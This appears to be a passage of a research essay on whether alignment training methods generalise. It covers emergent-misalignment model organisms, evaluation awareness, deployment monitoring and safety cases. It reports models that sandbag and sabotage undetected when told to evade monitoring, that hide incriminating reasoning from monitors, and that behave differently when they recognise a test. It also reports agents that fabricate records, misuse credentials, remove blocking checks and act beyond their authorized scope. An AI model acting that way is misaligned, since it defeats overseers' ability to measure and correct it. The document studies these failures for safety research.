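Another lesson from research on model organisms was that a model can lose abilities when it learns from text that a different model wrote. Researchers tested this by training Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus that reflect a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less self-interested, and they measured its effect by how often the model misbehaved in fictional scenarios involving murder and exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information. The model did lose some ability, scoring lower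 on a test of difficult science questions. To counter this, they added about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions to the training data.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | Science score | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | about 2% |
| Claude's and Qwen's answers, mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's afterwards | 71% | 41% |

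Training on Qwen's own answers restored the science score at whatever stage it was done, but doing it last also removed nearly all the benefit of the earlier training. The last row comes from an older series of runs, so the exact gap between 4% and 41% is uncertain. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that misbehaviour rates shifted between testing sessions. In one case, a difference of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both models in the same session.

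### Later training as a background condition

The third lesson was to check whether a trained behaviour survives further training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Chloe Li and colleagues had trained on the impermanence philosophy. One had only been fine-tuned on Claude's answers, while the other had first been midtrained on synthetic documents related to the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on Qwen's own answers to harmless questions.

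Misbehaviour rose again in both models while their science scores recovered. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. If a method had lowered misbehaviour from 40% to 10%, losses of that size would raise it back to about 36% without midtraining and 22% with it. Each curve comes from a single run, so the difference between the models may be partly due to chance.

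A developer who checked only the model's abilities after the last stage of training would have seen them improve. She would have had no reason to suspect that the safety training had worn off, because nothing in the later data was harmful.

Later training is therefore a background condition for any claim about a training method. If L is the training that comes afterwards, the effect a developer cares about is

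E[y(a, then L)] − E[y(L)]

and most experiments measure E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)], with no later training in either group. Chen and colleagues' honesty method, for instance, was the last thing that happened to Gemma. "This method reduces deception" could be true of models tested straight after the method and false of the same models a week later.

How much of the behaviour survives also depends on the kind of later training. The behaviour eroded more when de la Fuente and Conmy kept training the small set of added weights that had installed it than when they added a new set or trained all the weights. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much would survive the reinforcement learning that companies often do last.

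Harmless fine-tuning can also suppress a flaw. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, it nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, though prompts that resembled the insecure code still brought out a few. If almost any further training would suppress a flaw implanted in a model organism, a particular remedy's success is little evidence that the remedy itself made the difference. Researchers need a control organism that gets the same amount of harmless training, and should credit the remedy only with improvement beyond the control's.

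### Evidence about mechanisms

Knowing how an intervention works would give researchers a better basis for extending a result, because they could then look for the same mechanism in the target model. Three studies from 2026 use models' activations to look for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text.

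Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some prompts bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed and others don't. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmful advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and, in a second experiment, on answers in capital letters with a prompt asking for capitals. They then tried a range of other system prompts, and for each one compared the hidden state just before the model began to answer with the average hidden state in training. The table gives the rank correlation between this similarity and how often the behaviour came back, and the same correlation for similarity in meaning between the prompts.

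| Behaviour | Model size (billions of weights) | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A developer could compute the similarity for thousands of prompts and test only the most suspicious ones, which might include cues she would never have thought of. But the evidence is correlational, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their prompts explicitly asked for bad advice. Such a prompt might produce bad answers by itself and also put the model in a state like the one in training. To show that the state matters, researchers would have to change it directly while keeping the prompt the same.

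In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) intervened on a model's internal activity. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. They then looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that pushed the model's activations most towards misalignment. Three of the 368 candidate heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand.

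Next, they had each copy answer questions while they replaced the output of its top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
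| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

These heads therefore help cause the misalignment, although other parts must contribute too, especially in the medical copy. The rates come from only nine questions with 16 answers each. All three copies started from the same model, and Haseeb and Tahir didn't repeat the training with other seeds. The result makes it more likely that a fourth harmful dataset would act through the same heads in this model. It doesn't extend directly to a model with a different architecture, where nothing corresponds to "the second head in layer 21".

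Nadaf looked for something that researchers could identify separately in each model. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), these differences lay mostly in a few directions, which form a persona subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped more than 600 times as much as random subspaces would. They were present in the model before any harmful fine-tuning.

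Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. When he added activity along the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same strength had no such effect.

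This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the subspace is specific to misalignment. The model trained without it also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so removing the subspace may have made the model unable to play any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because the model may use it less.

The timing and form of the intervention also mattered. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning left misalignment almost unchanged (26.6% against 26.7%). Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes by removing a persona direction, which suggests that this part of the result extends beyond his model. But when they pushed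 a seven-billion-weight model away from that direction during fine-tuning, in a test with only one seed, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. A developer who knew only that the persona direction produces misalignment would probably have expected both interventions to reduce it.

### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a developer wants to extend Nadaf's result to a model fifty times as large. She needs evidence that harmful fine-tuning would work through the same mechanism in the larger model. She could get it by fine-tuning that model on harmful data with and without the persona subspace, but then she would have her answer and wouldn't need the small model. If she can't run that experiment, it seems she can't know whether the small model's result applies to the large one.

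The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Critics of animal research make the same objection, that scientists can't know whether an animal is a suitable model for humans unless they already know how the cause works in humans. Steel adds that a good answer has to work even though an animal and a person are never alike in every relevant way.

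His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the stand-in, then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. They can skip an earlier stage if any difference there would also show up at a later stage that they check. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. Both animals convert it into a dangerous by-product, which mice are far better at neutralizing. Human livers are more like rats' livers at this stage, so rats are the better guide. Toxicologists can establish this without a cancer trial on people, so they need to know something about the target, but not the answer they are looking for.

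The developer can similarly look for the persona subspace in the large model without any training, because finding it takes only prompts and the unmodified model. She can also add activity along it and see whether the answers become misaligned. If the subspace is missing, or adding activity along it has no effect, she has good reason not to rely on the small model.

Even if the large model passes both checks, she doesn't know whether fine-tuning would use the subspace. Steel's method works best when the cause has already acted in the target. People have been eating mouldy grain for centuries, so toxicologists can examine later stages of the process in human bodies. The developer's model hasn't had the new training yet, so the later stages of the mechanism don't exist in it.

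She could look at the very beginning of training instead, as Nadaf did for insecure code. He calculated how the first update of the weights would change the probability of misaligned answers. The insecure code pushed the model towards such answers about 7% harder than the same code with an educational framing did. The calculation also predicted fairly well which questions would shift most during the rest of training (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80). Yet by the end of training, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained with the educational framing, and possibly fewer.

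A better check would get closer to the final behaviour. The developer could briefly fine-tune the large model using a small set of added weights, which takes little compute, and also run the full treatment on a small model. König and colleagues recommend using several strategies in parallel where possible. The short trial could mislead her because the treatment is too weak, and the small-model trial could mislead her because of the model's size. If both trials show an effect in the same direction, a single flaw is less likely to explain the result. Agreement would be stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude, which could differ in the large model even if the mechanism is the same.

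## Test recognition, released models and behaviour in use

Even a developer who could train her largest model many times, with and without an intervention, would be comparing the models' behaviour in tests, when she wants to know how they behave with users. Capable models can often tell tests from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model says it recognizes the test. If a model is more honest when it recognizes a test, training that makes it better at recognizing tests will lower its measured rate of deception.

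### How recognition can pass for honesty

Suppose a model deceives in 2% of the test conversations it recognizes as tests and in 15% of all other conversations. At first it recognizes 20% of tests, so the measured rate of deception is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%

Training then raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

Measured deception has fallen by 63%, but the rate of deception in use is still 15% if the model never mistakes a user for a tester. If it makes that mistake in one real conversation out of ten, the rate is 13.7%.

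A control group wouldn't expose the error, because the untreated model would still score 12.4%. More seeds would reproduce the drop, and so would a held-out evaluation if the model recognized it equally often. The training did cause the score to fall, but the score is now a poor proxy for deception in use.

One check is to report deception separately for recognized and unrecognized tests. In this example the two rates stay at 2% and 15%, which shows that the overall drop in deception comes from the model recognizing more tests. Real results would be harder to interpret, because training also changes which tests are in each group. After training, only the most realistic fifth of the tests go unrecognized, and those may offer more or less temptation to deceive than the rest. The check also requires a way to measure recognition.

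### Reading recognition from a model's activations

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is. To avoid this, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked at the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the difference in activations between testing and deployment contexts to get a direction, called a linear probe. A prompt's score is how far its activations extend in that direction.

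Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, meaning it ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt about 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that used only prompt length reached 58%. The 82% is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same benchmark to pick the best of 80 layers.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the respective sets as test-like. It also tended to score scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived as more test-like than honest ones. This makes it harder to use such a probe to check an honesty method, because a change in deception could by itself shift the recognition score.

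A model may have this information without acting on it. In another experiment, the team instructed Llama to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Llama's behaviour therefore depended on the prompt's description of its situation, but pushing along the probe direction had very little effect.

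Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this work to six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair giving the model the same task, once from "a real user" and once from "an AI evaluator". They then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, from real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but below chance at several other layers, mostly in the two Olmo models. MASK prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the paired prompts used to build the probes matched in style and content.

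The models rarely mentioned a test. A language model scored 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (behaviour changed because of the test), and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or 3. A developer who counted only explicit remarks would conclude that these models hardly ever recognize a test.

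The probe was also poor at predicting which prompts would lead to such a remark. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The correlations are low partly because even a perfect ranking would give only about 0.4 when just 5% of answers score above zero.

To test for causal influence, Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the test-like end of the probe. The average score rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many answers were empty. The probe's direction can therefore affect how much a model talks about being tested. The researchers used MASK's prompts without its honesty scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the direction affects deception.

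The Olmo models also have public checkpoints from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of answers with any sign of awareness.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The probes could already separate tests from real conversations in the base models, and they did so better after supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary assistant training can therefore sharpen the distinction, so the worry in the worked example is not only theoretical. The format may explain some of the increase in the table, because the base models answered directly while the final ones reasoned in writing first, which left more room for remarks. The effect of pushing the activations grew at each stage in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest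 in the base version, although Heidari and colleagues write that it grew at each stage.

### When recognition makes a model look worse

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether an agent respects warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. This is the opposite of the worked example's assumption that recognition improves behaviour.

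Infobae's news report on the work, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real situations came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. These groups could differ in other ways, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what a model was told. Telling it only that it was in a test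 made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it.

Training could therefore raise a score by teaching models to guess what a test is for. If a model guesses correctly in half its attempts and wrongly in the rest, those success rates average 42%. If it guesses correctly in 80%, the average is about 54%, although the model is no more careful with real warnings. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

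The size of the gap also matters for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed sets of tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, fixed tests are useful for comparing models. But two models with the same test score could differ by 27 points in use if one had the smallest of the six gaps and the other the largest.

Tests made from real conversations are harder for models to recognize as tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, recommend them as a complement to written test prompts, which can be narrow and unrepresentative. In *deployment simulation*, developers have a new model respond in situations from past use and count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* evaluates this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4,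 the team made its predictions without knowing the outcome. The estimates were informative about misbehaviour after release. In the simulations, the models' awareness of being tested was much closer to its level in real traffic than it was in traditional tests. Tool responses remain difficult to simulate realistically, and a model may notice inconsistencies in them. Past conversations also can't include tasks that people will attempt only once they have the new model.

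### Comparing released models

Researchers who can't train large models can still compare the ones that companies have released. These comparisons cover full-sized models that people use, and they can show that one model deceives less than another in a given test. They are much weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the difference.

Calendar time is one reason. Imagine 20 released models, ten of which had honesty training, and suppose that honesty training has no effect.

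| Release date | Models with honesty training | Models without | Deception rate, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2 | 8 | 19% |
| Newer | 8 | 2 | 7% |

The average rate is 9.4% with honesty training and 16.6% without, a gap of 7.2 percentage points that comes entirely from the release dates. Comparing only models of similar age removes the gap. But if every newer model had had honesty training, this comparison would be impossible for the newer models.

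Infobae reports that OpenAI has found each generation of models better at recognizing tests, so newer models may recognize a test that seemed realistic to older ones. Changes in test scores over several years could therefore be partly due to better recognition, which could raise or lower scores.

Researchers can infer a causal effect from such a comparison only if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcomes if developers had trained both in the same way. König and colleagues point out that nobody can test this using only data on released models. Researchers can adjust for known differences, but companies routinely keep even the number of weights in their commercial models secret. The makers of open models often don't disclose the mix of pretraining data, which is likely to affect behaviour.

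The samples of released models are small too. The data mix alone can have thousands of components, and few large training runs are fully documented, so researchers ignore most of the differences between models and assume that the rest have simple effects. Without such assumptions, a statistical model with as many adjustable numbers as there are released models could usually fit the scores perfectly without explaining them. Combining several model families gives a larger sample but averages over effects that may differ between families. Estimating each family's effect separately takes more models per family than researchers have.

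Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September and compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. With that many tasks, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison still covers only two models. OpenAI also changed many things between them, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change.

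The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. In a hypothetical case, Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches 40. Flags fall by half, but misbehaviour falls by only a fifth. Other alignment tests also favoured Astra, but a developer needs the monitor's detection rate for each model to know how much behaviour improved.

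The tests also change, so scores from different versions don't belong in one trend. OpenAI (2026) notes in the system card for Astra that it updated some of the alignment tests on 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, and gives Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

Comparing companies is even harder because they may not measure the same thing. OpenAI called Astra the most aligned model available anywhere. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, asks how OpenAI defines "aligned" and why it ranks Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

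### Conditions of use

An intervention can change behaviour in some kinds of use but not others. A claim about deception in released models should therefore specify at least the model's tools, system prompt, task length, users, and incentives to deceive.

Tools let AI agents deceive in new ways, such as by falsifying a file or misreporting what they did. Infobae reports that adversarial audits at OpenAI found models that fabricated records without telling the user, used other people's credentials and removed checks that were blocking their progress. An honesty method tested only on questions and answers may have no effect on these behaviours. OpenAI tested Astra separately in web browsing and in professional computer environments, where it was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

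The system prompt can bring back behaviour that training suppressed, as in the experiments on inoculation. Ordinary instructions can also affect behaviour. Infobae describes a case in which a user told an agent at OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off.

A long task gives a model more chances to misbehave. If it deceives at any given step with probability 0.1%, independently of the other steps, it will deceive at least once in 1% of ten-step tasks and 63% of thousand-step tasks. Long tasks can also bring out failures that don't occur in short ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's limited use of a model trained for long-running work. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built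 new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. A developer's claim based on the earlier tests would have been about short tasks, even if the developer didn't realize it.

Some models treat users differently by design. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and Astra applies separate limits for users under 18. Average results for unflagged adults don't describe how it behaves with flagged users or minors.

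Incentives may be the easiest condition to overlook, because they depend on the model's job. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, the same assistant model deceived far more as a house seller than as a nutritionist. Tests in which the model has nothing to gain from lying are weak evidence of how it will behave as a salesman, or as an agent reporting on its own unfinished work.

### Safety cases

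Developers can set out such conditions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The conclusion applies only to that context, so an argument that a model is safe for company programmers doesn't cover its release to the public.

A general causal claim about a training method can be one premise in an argument about how a particular model behaves in use. Suppose a developer argues that her new model rarely deceives the programmers who use it, and cites experiments in which a method she used lowered deception in 18 of 20 starting models. She also has to show that her model resembles the 18 rather than the other two, that later training hasn't undone the effect, and that the experiments resemble the programmers' work. Each of these premises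 needs its own evidence. Tests of the finished model are also evidence for her conclusion, and they don't rely on any claim about the method.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It expects it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

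Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and monitor agents live with the power to pause a run. They should also track how often models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold would catch the worked example only if recognition were measured by more than models' open remarks. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company.

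By November OpenAI was applying the idea more widely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. A safety argument of this kind can hold even if the training method failed, as long as the other safeguards would prevent serious harm.

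In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer), that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if monitors would have missed it. In September OpenAI reported that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's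 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### What one failed model shows

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

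The failure to meet the release standard does not show that OpenAI's alignment training doesn't work, even though the company had presented the original Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. A release standard is a fixed threshold, and a method can cut violations from 10% of tasks to 4% and still miss a standard of 1%. Because there is no comparable model trained without the method, the failure refutes neither the universal nor the average reading of the claim.

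The case does refute the stronger claim that any model trained in this way is safe to release. Several such cases can also count against a claim about how often a method fails. If at most 5% of models keep a flaw after the training, the chance that at least two out of three independently trained models keep it is about 0.7% or less, so two such failures would be good reason to doubt the 5% figure. This works only if all three models are known, because failures attract attention and news reports will include too many of them.

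### From a method to one checkpoint

A developer with a finished checkpoint has to combine what she knows about the method with the result of testing this particular model. Suppose 10% of models trained with a method keep a serious flaw. A test catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
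| Flawed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sound | 855 | 45 | 900 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are flawed, so a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of having the flaw. A flagged model has a 64% chance, so being flagged doesn't prove that it is flawed. In general,

P(flawed | pass) = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

where f is the share of models that keep the flaw, s is the share of flawed models that the test catches, and w is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags.

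If flawed models often recognize the test and behave well in it, s will be lower. If s is 30%, 70 flawed models pass along with the 855 sound ones, and the chance that a passing model is flawed rises to 7.6%.

A training method can change both the share of models that are flawed (f) and the share of flawed models that the test catches (s). Suppose a new method reduces the share of flawed models from 10% to 5% but also makes flawed models better at recognizing tests, so the test catches 30% of them instead of 80%. A model that passes then has a 3.7% chance of being flawed, compared with 2.3% under the old method. The developer therefore has less reason to trust a passing model, even though the new method produces fewer flawed ones.

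The 10% failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If the developer knows something about her model that affects the method's success, she should use the failure rate among similar models. If half of all models with previous negotiation training keep the flaw, one that passes the test has a 17% chance of being flawed. She may also have little idea of the rate. Three successful training runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, at which a passing model would have a 26% chance of being flawed.

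A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the original numbers, a model that passes two equally good independent tests has about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. If models can recognise both tests by the same features, a flawed model that passes one will pass the other, and the chance of a flaw may stay close to 2.3%. Changing the training until the model passes is also risky, because the changes may teach it to pass the test without removing the flaw.

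Monitoring a model in use can add evidence that doesn't depend on a test looking real. Suppose a flawed model would deceive in 1% of conversations, and monitors would catch half of those cases. If they find nothing in the first 1,000 conversations, the 2.3% chance that the model is flawed falls to about 0.02%. If they would catch only one case in a hundred, the chance falls only to 2.1%.
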